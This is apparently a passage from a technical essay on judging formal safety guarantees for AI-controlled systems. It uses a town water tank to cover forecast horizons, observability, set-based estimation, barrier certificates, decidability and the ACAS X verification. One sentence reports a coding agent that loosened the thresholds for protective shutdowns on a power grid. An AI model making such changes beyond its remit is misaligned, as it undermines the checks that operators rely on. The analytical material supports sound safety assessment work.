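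The new guarantee depends on another fitted regularity, this time in the fire brigade's records. A limit with a physical cause, such as the most water the outlet pipe can carry, is safer because it holds whatever people do. But if the pipe can carry 160 m³ an hour, the town also needs a bigger pump.

### How far ahead a forecast holds

The tank is forgiving about its starting point. If the first reading is wrong by 10 m³ and the flows are the same, the forecast is still wrong by 10 m³ a day later. In many other systems the error grows. If it grows exponentially at rate λ, it reaches the largest error that the user can tolerate after a time

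T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

T is the predictability horizon. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. An error that starts at 0.1% then takes about 13 days to reach 10%. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds less than 7 days, and doubling the horizon takes a hundredfold improvement. Because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, better instruments soon stop being worth their cost.

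The formula assumes that λ is the same for errors of every size. In the atmosphere, small errors in small eddies grow much faster than large errors in large weather systems, which meteorologists call the "real" butterfly effect. Suppose that in the example each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds a stretch of growth twice as fast as the one before. The first reduction adds 3.3 days to the horizon, the next 1.7, and the next 0.8. All possible reductions together add less than a week, so the horizon stays finite however precise the measurements are.

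For weather, that ceiling is usually put at two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. It also cites a 2019 estimate that initial errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

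"Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model" challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasts. The researchers took GraphCast, a learned weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions for dates throughout 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill remained after 30 days. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different learned model, the error fell by 21% at most, so part of the adjustment only corrected for errors in GraphCast. They also chose the conditions with hindsight, and it isn't known whether anyone could find them in real time. A guarantee requires the operator to know the starting state before the weather happens, so two weeks is still the safer assumption.

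Learned models can also mislead an assessor about λ. An assessor can estimate λ by running a model twice from almost the same starting point and measuring how fast the two runs separate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tried this on a standard test system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, errors grew at about one-eighth of the true rate. With that rate, the formula would give a horizon of more than 100 days instead of 13.

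Oddly, the same network forecast the slow variables better than one trained on complete data. So a network with this slow growth can still forecast well, but it is a poor basis for judging how reliable its forecasts are. An assessor should estimate the horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and be wary of relying on the spread between a fitted model's runs.

### Systems that forget their starting point

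In a contracting system, by contrast, two copies that receive the same inputs become more and more alike, however differently they started. For example, a vat of warm liquid might lose a fifth of its excess over room temperature every hour. If the operator's first reading is wrong by 10 °C, the forecast for ten hours later is wrong by only about 1 °C, even without another reading.

The error stays bounded even under continuing disturbances. Suppose an unknown source can also push the vat's temperature up or down by as much as 0.5 °C each hour. The error next hour is then at most 0.8 times the present error plus 0.5 °C, and it settles at or below 2.5 °C. This limit holds indefinitely, so there is no predictability horizon. Contracting systems are therefore much easier to guarantee, because errors don't accumulate even when the modeller knows the starting state and the disturbances only roughly.

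The tank is not contracting, and its outflow can be anything from 40 to 105 m³ per hour, so without readings the range of possible volumes widens by 65 m³ every hour. After 11 hours the range is wider than the band between the limits. The guarantee still holds because the controller reads the volume every hour and acts on it, which works if the sensor error is small.

Feedback can control systems much less stable than the tank. A broomstick balanced on a still palm falls over in a second or two, but people can keep it upright for minutes by constantly moving their hand. A controller needs a predictability horizon longer than the delay between a reading and the effect of the correction, and actions strong enough to push the system back. Dalrymple's criterion on starting conditions is therefore stricter than real-time control requires, though it seems about right for long-term planning, where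 nobody can correct a mistake for years.

### Bounding a statistic instead of predicting a path

A guarantee rarely requires an exact forecast. The double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic, and nobody can predict its position a few minutes ahead. But if nothing adds energy to it, it can never swing higher than its initial energy allows. This limit follows from conservation of energy, and it holds forever because the modeller has bounded the energy that comes in from outside.

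Averages can provide limits too. Suppose the tank serves 10,000 households, each of which uses between 0 and 20 litres in a given hour, with a mean of 7. Nobody can predict when a particular family will run a bath. But if the households act independently, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, limits the probability that total use exceeds its mean by t or more to

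exp(−2t² / (n b²)),

where n is the number of households and b is the width of the range for each. The mean total is 70 m³. For t = 5 m³, the formula gives a probability of less than 4 in a million that the town uses 75 m³ or more in that hour.

The calculation works only if people act independently. On a hot evening, many people water their gardens at once, so it no longer applies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly says that the approach suits problems that depend on individual people's actions only if those actions reliably average out.

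### Whether the worst threats are too complex to model

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a future in which DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and AI systems that design biological molecules would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans.

Andrew Dickson attacked this idea in a 2024 essay, arguing that the most serious AI threats all involve an AI system acting on complicated surroundings that include people, so a model of the threat has to include human bodies and minds. For example, a DNA sequence can do harm as the genome of a new virus or through insertion into a person's cells, among other ways. Dickson thought that precisely predicting the effects of the virus alone would require simulating it and a whole human body over several years. The leading simulation Dickson cited covered 20 minutes in the life of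 one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Biologists have since got further with the simple cell. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its complete cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth and division. According to R&D World, the simulation averaged the behaviour of individual molecules instead of tracking every atom, and over repeated runs the length of the cycle came within two minutes of the real cell's on average. This does little to show that a human body could be modelled, since a body is far more complex than a bacterium. It suggests that a model can get a statistic right without following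 every molecule, although the team used imaging data to constrain the cell's growth, and an accurate average does not limit what any one cell will do.

The defence is that a safety check needs much less detail than Dickson supposed. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of detail, but to show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that it cannot get into their cells. A checker could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, the check would take 150,000 of these small calculations and would not require simulating a body. It would also forbid some useful gene therapies, as one would expect from a sound over-approximation.

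This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulated body would do, but it leaves a hard problem unsolved. Looking at proteins in pairs is not obviously sound, since some viruses need several proteins to act together; herpes simplex, for example, uses four to enter a cell. A sequence can also code for a toxin, which does harm without any virus. The rule for whether two proteins interact is a closure relation, so the proof needs a bound on its error for proteins that nobody has made. Even according to the defence, the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

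In a comment on the defence, Omohundro gave a much simpler reading of the proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. On this reading, the machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe, so the world model has to cover electronics and protection against tampering, but no biology. This is far more feasible, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which refers to designs "provably safe for humans". The critics therefore had grounds for the more ambitious reading. Dalrymple and colleagues include both versions. One of their examples calls for a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and elsewhere they suggest synthesizers that provably cannot make certain named pathogens.

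With a list of approved sequences, the board has to assess the biology itself, and the machine rejects every useful sequence the board has not yet considered. A list of forbidden pathogens is less restrictive but does not block new ones. With either list, someone could order harmless-looking fragments and join them elsewhere, where the proof does not apply.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the worry that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. They point out that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, as the landlord's did by allowing a small chance of error at each step. But if a model with hourly steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the proof supports only 42% confidence over a year.

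They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every plan. Finally, they reply that any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but proponents of most other approaches don't call the result a guarantee.

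A sceptic who commented on the defence complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method works, but powerful AI to show why it matters. The complaint has some force. It also shows how little Dickson's argument tells an assessor about a water system. The model of the tank includes thousands of people without simulating any of them, because only the amount of water they draw matters, and a pipe limits that. Chatbots are a poor fit, as the defence acknowledges, because an answer can do harm through whatever a single reader decides to do with it, and no useful range covers that.

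## Checking whether the state can be measured

The water tank's controller runs the pump when the volume is at or below 305 m³, so it needs a measurement of the volume. The proof in the previous section assumed every hourly reading was exact. Real gauges have errors, and many systems contain important quantities that no instrument measures.

The assessor has to check whether the measurements that arrive during operation are enough to work out the state, and whether they arrive in time. A large set of historical data does not guarantee this. A water company may have ten years of meter readings, bills and pump logs that help to fit a model of demand, but the controller acts on the current state, which here is the volume of water in the tank, and old records do not show that.

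### Observability

A system is observable if the available measurements, together with the known inputs, determine its state. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept around 1960, and the usual test for linear systems bears his name. Write the state as a list x of n numbers, which the model multiplies by a matrix A at each step, and write the reading as Cx. The first reading then gives Cx, the second CAx, the third CA²x, and each is an equation about the same starting state. Stacking n of them gives the observability matrix

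O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹],

where semicolons separate the rows. The system is observable if and only if O has rank n, which means that n of its rows are independent of one another. Readings after the nth add no independent equations.

Suppose a treatment pond contains two pollutants, a and b, and a meter measures only their total. If both decay by 10% a day, the rows of O are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and nobody can work out the amount of each pollutant from the readings. If the total starts at 100 kg, the daily readings are 100, 90, 81 and so on, whatever the split. Even readings taken every second for a year would not show how much of the total was a.

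Suppose instead that b decays by 50% a day. The rows are then (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), so the rank is 2 and two readings are enough. If the readings are 100 and 70, then a + b = 100 and 0.9a + 0.5b = 70, so the pond started with 50 kg of each.

The test gives only a yes or no, which can mislead. If each reading may be wrong by 1 kg, the estimate of a in this example may be wrong by 3.75 kg, which is tolerable. If b instead decays by 12% a day, the rank is still 2, so the system still passes the test, but the possible error in a rises to 94 kg in a pond that contains about 100 kg. Waiting ten days between the two readings cuts that error to about 18 kg. An assessor who is told that a system is observable should also ask how much the calculation magnifies errors in the readings.

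A system can also fail the test harmlessly, for example when the specification limits only the total. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives the exact condition for recovering a chosen quantity without the full state. For linear systems, the row that defines the quantity must be a combination of the rows of O. When the decay rates are equal, the total, with row (1, 1), still meets this condition, but a alone, with row (1, 0), does not. Even then, if only a is poisonous and its limit is 120 kg, a reading of 100 kg proves safety, because there can be at most 101 kg of a after allowing for the meter's error.

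### Carrying a set of possible states

Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 20 m³ either way. A reading of 310 m³ then means the volume is between 290 and 330 m³. The proof has to cover every volume in that range, so the controller may leave the pump off only if the lowest one would still leave at least 200 m³ in the tank after an hour of the greatest outflow. That requires reading − 20 − 105 ≥ 200, which raises the threshold from 305 to 325 m³.

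The rest of the proof changes little. When the reading is at or below 325, the true volume is at most 345, and an hour of pumping raises it to at most 425. When the reading is above 325, the true volume is above 305. The tank's limits leave so much room that a similar rule works with any gauge accurate to within about 257 m³. If the upper limit were 400 m³ instead of 900, the gauge would have to be accurate to within 7.5 m³. Judging whether a sensor is accurate enough therefore requires knowing how much room the domain's limits leave, as well as what is on the sensor's data sheet.

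Makers often state the accuracy on a data sheet at 95% confidence, which would allow 438 of a year's 8,760 hourly readings to fall outside the range. A proof that treats ±20 as a firm limit requires every reading to fall within it. Averaging many readings reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct a gauge that reads 30 m³ too high every time.

A controller can estimate the state more precisely by tracking every state consistent with all the readings so far, rather than using only the latest one. Suppose the reading at ten o'clock is 500 m³, so the volume is between 480 and 520. With the pump off, the tank loses between 40 and 105 m³ in an hour, so at eleven it must hold between 375 and 480. If the eleven o'clock reading is 390, that reading alone puts the volume between 370 and 410. Combining the two ranges narrows it to between 375 and 410.

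This is set-valued estimation. Let S be the set of states possible now, W the set of possible disturbances and V the set of possible measurement errors. The next set contains every state

x′ = f(x, u) + w, with x in S and w in W, such that y − Cx′ is in V,

where f is the model's rule, u is the controller's action and y is the new reading. If the eleven o'clock reading had been 340, no volume would have satisfied both conditions, and the set would have been empty. An empty set proves that an assumption is false, though it doesn't identify which one: the gauge may be faulty, or a main may have burst.

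Dalrymple proposed a similar monitor for the sensor inputs and state estimates that a safety certificate relies on. A sceptic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee for the tank holds only if the gauge is accurate and the flows stay within their limits, and the operator learns from an empty set that one of these conditions has failed.

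### When the set becomes too wide

For the tank, the set is a range between two numbers. With more quantities, it becomes a shape in many dimensions, which a computer can rarely calculate exactly. *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis* (2025) divides the methods for estimating the set into two families. Interval observers track a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, while set-based methods build, step by step, a geometric shape that contains the state. Both assume that errors and disturbances are unknown but bounded.

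To stay sound, these methods use a simpler shape that contains the true set of states, but that shape can also include many states outside the set. If pollutants a and b in the pond add up to 100 kg, the true set is a line from 100 kg of a to 100 kg of b. The smallest box around that line also includes 100 kg of each, or 200 kg in total. The next step starts from the box, so the surplus can grow.

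Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, tested 14 estimators on the same simulated systems. In the hardest test, water ran through a chain of 30 tanks, 21 of which had gauges. Each gauge was accurate to about 1% of the starting level, and the estimators were given the exact inflows. Only three estimators completed all 100 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. Three failed because the computation was too large, and eight because their sets of possible states grew until the calculation ran into negative water levels, for which the equations have no solution. One of the three that finished took more than a second to compute each half-second step, which is too slow for live use.

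The simulated tanks had no faults. With six tanks, 12 of the 14 estimators kept working. Holzinger and Althoff used compromise settings, so a specialist could probably get better results from any one method. They found much tighter bounds on the quantities with sensors than on those without. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works on one substation or reactor will work on a network of them.

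Guaranteed sets can be about as narrow as ordinary estimates. Engineers usually use a Kalman filter, which combines a model with noisy readings to give a best estimate and a margin of error. In *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021), the sets were about as large as a Kalman filter's three-sigma margins, which cover 99.7% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. The sets covered every case, provided the noise stayed within the stated limits.

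A set is too wide when no single action is safe for every state in it. The controller can safely leave the pump off if the lowest possible volume is at least 305 m³, and can safely run it if the highest is at most 820 m³. At least one of these conditions holds whenever the set is no more than 515 m³ wide. A fresh reading gives a set at most 40 m³ wide, and each hour without another adds 65 m³. After seven hours the set is up to 495 m³ wide and a safe action still exists, but after eight it can be 560 m³ wide and there may be none. A controller that tracks the set therefore needs a new reading at least every eight hours.

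### What breaks a measurement

The eight-hour figure covers sparse sampling and lost readings if it is stated as an assumption. Li and colleagues give a good example from a proof that allows at most k of any m consecutive readings to be missing. For the tank, the condition would be at most seven missing of any eight consecutive readings. Such statements are uncommon. In their survey, sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for modelling.

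Delay has a similar effect. If each reading arrives an hour late and the pump was off during that hour, the tank may have lost another 105 m³, so the threshold rises from 325 to 430 m³. Laboratory assays are an extreme case. A culture test for bacteria takes about a day, and in a day the town draws at least 960 m³, more than a full tank. The result can show that the treatment works in general, but it arrives after people have drunk most of the water the sample came from, too late for the controller to use in deciding whether to shut the outlet. Makers of biological drugs have the same problem with some tests on cell cultures.

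Unrecorded changes to the structure are harder to notice, because every instrument may still be working. If a maintenance crew closes a valve that divides the tank into two chambers, with the gauge in only one, the gauge still gives the right level for that chamber. But the controller now has little information about the other chamber, and the matrices in Kálmán's test still describe the undivided tank. Grid operators have a similar problem when households install solar panels that nobody adds to the network model.

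The usual protection against a faulty sensor is to install several. If each of three gauges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they share a power supply that fails on 1 day in 10,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher. The aircraft battery whose fault also cut power to the smoke valves had the same kind of flaw. Gauges of the same model, calibrated by the same technician on the same morning, are not independent either.

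Falsified readings are worse than random faults, because whoever falsifies them can choose plausible values. Comparing readings with the model catches careless falsification, but a person who knows the model can stay within the range it allows. Independent sensors help more. If at least two of three gauges are accurate to 20 m³, the middle reading is also within 20 m³ of the truth, whatever the third gauge shows. This fails if two gauges give false readings that agree, so the proof needs an assumption about how many sensors one person could corrupt, which depends on locks, passwords and staff.

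### The state, the harm and their proxies

The specification covers the volume of water in the tank, but the harm is that people have no water. If a main bursts between the tank and the town, taps run dry while the volume stays within its limits, and the company finds out when customers call. The number of calls is a poor proxy for the harm at night, when most customers are asleep.

The gauge also measures a proxy for the state. Many gauges measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and software uses it to calculate the depth and then the volume. If 30 m³ of silt has settled there, the calculated volume is 30 m³ too high, which is outside the ±20 m³ limit even though the gauge is working correctly. Insulin pumps have a similar problem, because the usual sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose by several minutes. If the lag is ten minutes and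 blood glucose can fall by 0.1 mmol/L a minute, a patient with a reading of 5 mmol/L may already be at 4.

A proxy for the state is acceptable if someone can bound the gap between the two and include that bound in the measurement error. The harm doesn't need live measurement if the model connects it to the state, but someone has to measure it eventually to check whether that connection is right. For example, a record of volumes always staying within limits is not evidence that the town had water. Proxies for harm deserve more suspicion than proxies for the state, because the gap between the proxy and the harm often depends on what people notice and report.

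Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a specification to refer to things that nobody observes, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. A verifier can handle such a variable inside a model, but no instrument measures it during operation, so a monitor could not detect that the system had broken the specification. The operator would have to monitor something else and justify using it to judge whether the system meets the specification.

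### Whether initial conditions can be measured in enough detail

Dickson also argued that even with a perfect model, a prover needs data about the initial state of the relevant part of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from observations and treating uncertainty conservatively. Dickson objected that they offer no solution beyond this, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

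Dickson illustrated this with a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain that Google scientists completed in 2024, after several years of work. The fragment, about a millionth of a brain, contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. People had checked only hundreds of the cells by hand, and one of the scientists thought a map of a whole brain unlikely within the next few decades. Dickson concluded that the data for strong guarantees would not be available for most AI threats in the near term. If anything, the example understates the difficulty, because the map shows the structure of a dead sample, and the state of a living brain also includes what its cells are doing.

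*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only a deterministic model, which predicts a single course of events, needs complete initial conditions, and that a bound is enough for other models. The tank example supports this reply, since the controller never has an exact value for the volume, let alone the position of each litre of water.

A true bound is easy to find, but it may be too wide to be useful. Suppose the controller knows only that the volume is between 200 and 900 m³. If the volume is 250, leaving the pump off could take it down to 145. If it is 880, running the pump could take it up to 960. Neither setting is safe for the whole range, so the controller needs a measurement, though a crude one will do. The assessor therefore has to find out whether the available measurements narrow the range enough that some useful action is safe throughout it, rather than whether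 anyone can measure everything.

The sceptic who approved of monitoring called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find sound bounds narrow enough to prove something. That is too sweeping, because the tank has such bounds as long as its assumptions hold. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. That is much harder, because no instrument measures a person's beliefs to within known limits, as a gauge does for the volume in a tank.

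Toxicity lies between the two. A set certain to contain the patient includes people with every known allergy. Penicillin can kill people who are severely allergic to it, so a specification that forbids any death across that set also forbids penicillin. Doctors can narrow the set a great deal by asking about past reactions and doing a skin test, without mapping anyone's cells, although some risk remains. They can do this because they already know which property of the patient matters. Dickson's objection still holds for a molecule nobody has made before, because doctors don't know which test to run.

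## Checking whether actions are bounded and the proof is computable

The proof for the town's water tank needed only two cases, because the controller can only turn the pump on or off. A proof has to cover every action the controller might take in every state it might face, so a short list of permitted actions saves a lot of work. Engineers can also test each action on the list in advance, which they can't do for an AI system that writes emails or runs arbitrary code.

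### What a small command can set off

A short list is not enough, because a tiny command can have a large effect. Suppose the AI system is allowed to use a single-bit command to open or close a flushing valve that drains 300 m³ an hour from the tank. With the valve open and the pump on, the tank can lose 300 + 105 − 120 = 285 m³ an hour, so a tank that holds 600 m³ could reach its lower limit of 200 m³ in 84 minutes.

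Configuration changes are worse, because their effects last until somebody reverses them. Suppose the AI system may also edit the volume at which the pump starts. Changing it from 305 to 0 m³ moves no water, but it keeps the pump off, so even a full tank can reach the lower limit in under seven hours. The earlier proof doesn't cover this because it assumed the starting volume was fixed at 305 m³. The modeller has to add the setting to the model's state or forbid the change. Marklund and colleagues' coding agent made this kind of change when it loosened the thresholds for protective shutdowns on a grid. Installing software is the extreme case, because one permitted command can replace the whole control rule.

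For each action, the assessor should first look for limits on both size and rate. If a controller can raise a pressure setting by at most 1% per command but can send a command every second, it can raise the setting by 82% in a minute. A timer that lets the flushing valve open for at most ten minutes a day limits the loss to 50 m³ a day, provided the AI system cannot reprogram the timer.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how quickly it can be undone. Closing the valve stops the loss but does not put the water back. An hour of flushing can use 285 m³, and the pump may regain as little as 15 m³ an hour, so replacing that water can take 19 hours. A dose of insulin cannot be taken back once given, so a monitor that detects the mistake afterwards is of limited use.

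Reaction time matters when equipment fails. If the valve might stick open and a crew needs two hours to reach it, the tank could lose 570 m³ in that time, so it should hold at least 770 m³ before the AI system opens the valve.

Disturbances need limits too, and the controller's actions have to be strong enough to counter the worst of them. The pump can supply 120 m³ an hour, which is enough for the usual outflow of up to 105 but not for the 165 during a fire. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) faced the same problem with aircraft. No strategy can guarantee an escape from another aircraft that manoeuvres better, so their proofs need a limit on how hard the other aircraft can accelerate up or down.

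### Reachable sets

Once the actions and disturbances are bounded, one can try to compute the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system can reach. The specification holds if that set contains no unsafe state.

Suppose the town's tank holds exactly 500 m³, the gauge is exact, and the pump runs whenever the volume is at or below 305. The possible volumes are then:

- After one hour: 395 to 460, because the pump is off and the tank loses between 40 and 105.
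- After two hours: 290 to 420, for the same reason.
- After three hours: above 200 and at most 385. Volumes from 290 to 305 gain between 15 and 80 because the pump is on, while volumes above 305 lose between 40 and 105.
- After four hours: above 200 and at most 385 again.

Since the set has stopped changing, it will be the same after every later hour, so four rounds of arithmetic are enough to cover all future time.

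In many systems the set never stops changing, or its shape becomes too complicated to describe. The tank is a simple hybrid system, meaning it combines continuous change with sudden switches. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) notes that nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most hybrid systems. Engineers can compute a larger set that contains it, which carries the risk of surplus states described in the section on measurement. They can also avoid computing the set.

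### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states where the system starts from the states it must never enter. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives three conditions for a system that changes continuously:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system can start.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is falling, so dB/dt < 0.

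To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to pass through a state where B is rising through zero. But B is always decreasing when it equals zero, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

Take a small reservoir whose level is x centimetres above its target, while the pumping rate is y centimetres a minute above normal. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y,

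so that extra water drains away and the controller pumps less when the level is high. Both x and y start between −3 and 3, and the level is unsafe if it is 6 cm or more from the target in either direction. Try B = x² + y² − 25. At the start x² + y² is at most 18, so B is at most −7. In an unsafe state x² is at least 36, so B is at least 11. The rate of change is

dB/dt = 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²),

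which is −50 wherever B = 0. All three conditions hold, and nobody had to work out a single path.

The same calculation shows how much disturbance the guarantee can tolerate. If rain or leakage changes the level by an extra w centimetres a minute, dB/dt gains a term 2xw. Where B = 0, x is between −5 and 5, so this term is at most 10 times the size of w. The proof therefore still holds for any disturbance smaller than 5 cm a minute, and an assessor can compare this limit with rainfall records.

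The hard part is finding B. A modeller who tried x² + 10y² − c would fail for every positive c, because B would be rising at the boundary points where x = −2y, even though the reservoir is just as safe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out that failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe. One standard formulation of the search is NP-hard, according to *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), so no known method is fast on all large cases.

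### The cost of more variables

A simple way to check a model is to divide the range of each variable into ten intervals and examine every combination. Six variables give 10⁶ combinations, which a computer checking a million per second can finish in one second. Twenty variables give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take the same computer about three million years.

If the twenty variables belong to ten parts with two variables each, and the team can check each part separately, it has to check only 100 cells per part, or 1,000 in total. Checking the parts separately requires proved interfaces, which consist of limits on everything that passes between the parts and a proof that each part keeps its outputs within their limits as long as its inputs stay within theirs. Even if each part needs a third variable to represent its input, the total is only 10,000 cells.

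Interfaces between parts can cause two problems, the first of which is circular reasoning. A pumping station may work properly as long as the pressure in the pipes is normal, and the pressure may be normal as long as the station works. Both statements can be true even if both parts fail together. A sound argument has to show that both start within their limits, and that if both have stayed within them so far, both will stay within them at the next step. The second problem is that overestimates accumulate. If each proof overstates the range of a part's output by 10%, the final range for a chain of ten parts can be about 2.6 times as wide as it should be.

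Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026) recommend this modular approach for machines that contain large AI models, because verifying such a model directly scales very badly. They would limit the proofs to smaller components and the interfaces between them. But they list the fidelity of the simplified models as an open problem and warn that writing down a component's assumptions and intended behaviour guarantees nothing by itself.

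The number of variables is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. A quadratic barrier function like the reservoir's has at most 231 coefficients in twenty variables, far fewer than 10²⁰ cells, and if one exists a computer may find it quickly. The structure of the problem matters more, and the assessor can test it with ARIA's scalability criterion. If the proofs for versions with two, four and six variables take 1, 100 and 10,000 seconds and the pattern continues, eight variables will take about 12 days and ten will take about three years. If the times are 1, 2 and 3 seconds instead, twenty variables should take about ten seconds. Dalrymple's preference for domains with many moving parts over domains that are just very inefficient to compute seems right, provided the parts interact through a few links that someone can bound.

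### What no algorithm can decide

A hybrid automaton is the standard mathematical model of a hybrid system. It consists of modes, each with its own rules for continuous change, and the jumps between them. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm a second when a valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm a second when it is in the other.

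The verifier must determine whether such an automaton can reach an unsafe state. In general this is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every automaton. Henzinger and colleagues showed that even quite simple automata can simulate a basic computer, so an algorithm that always answered the safety question correctly could also determine whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

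They also found a class for which an algorithm exists. Its members are rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change stays between fixed limits, as in the tank with the valve. Two further restrictions are necessary:

- The automaton never compares two variables that have different limits on their rates.
- Whenever the limits on a variable's rate change, the variable gets a new value that doesn't depend on its old one.

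Without either restriction, the problem is undecidable again. A set of ordinary clocks plus a single stopwatch, which can pause and resume, is enough.

Most physical quantities break the rule about new values. The water level in a tank, for example, does not reset when a valve turns, though a timer can. Limiting the time horizon only partly solves this. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that it makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, even without new values at each switch. If variables can both rise and fall, reachability is still undecidable.

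These undecidability results rule out an algorithm that works for every member of a class, but a particular member may be easy to check. The town's tank took four rounds of arithmetic. Over a fixed number of hourly steps, its model reduces to a finite list of linear inequalities, which a computer can always settle. A verifier may also return "unknown", which the operator can treat as a refusal. Undecidability is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a tool settles every case. It is a poor reason to reject a domain, and size is a much more common obstacle.

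### A worked case from aviation

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the older TCAS. It chooses among 16 instructions to the pilot about vertical movement, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", plus a "clear of conflict" message that requires no action. The harm is easy to define, since a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The problem looks close to ideal on the checks so far.

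ACAS X chooses each instruction using an enormous table of scores, which a computer optimised to prevent collisions without disturbing pilots too often. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) thought the table too large to verify directly. They first used a theorem prover to establish a safe region for each instruction. If the encounter starts inside the region and the pilot follows the instruction, the aircraft never come too close. They then checked whether the table gives each instruction only inside its safe region.

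The proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. Assuming straight-line flight made the proof easier, because it let the team reduce a three-dimensional encounter to two dimensions. Even so, the algebra involved 18 variables and simplifying it took most of the effort, according to a longer account of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

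The table has seven dimensions, including distance, relative height and the previous instruction, and 648,591,384,375 grid points. The team checked every point, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Two more variables with ten values each would have increased the time to more than two years.

When the pilot took three seconds to react, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's instruction failed the safety condition but another instruction would have passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no instruction passed, so it is not a safety rate.

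In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude well before they met horizontally. ACAS X issues "do not climb", the pilot levels off at once, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of timing in the table, which the designers then began improving.

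Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. The model assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, but ACAS X often corrects it a few seconds later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the count fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they expected the pilot to react. They call the comparison a test of the table, not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between grid points and, in the middle of a cell, may issue an instruction that is not the best one at any of the cell's corners. The designers had also found one of the faults independently, by simulation. The proof's main contribution was a criterion that a computer could apply to hundreds of billions of cases without simulating what followed.

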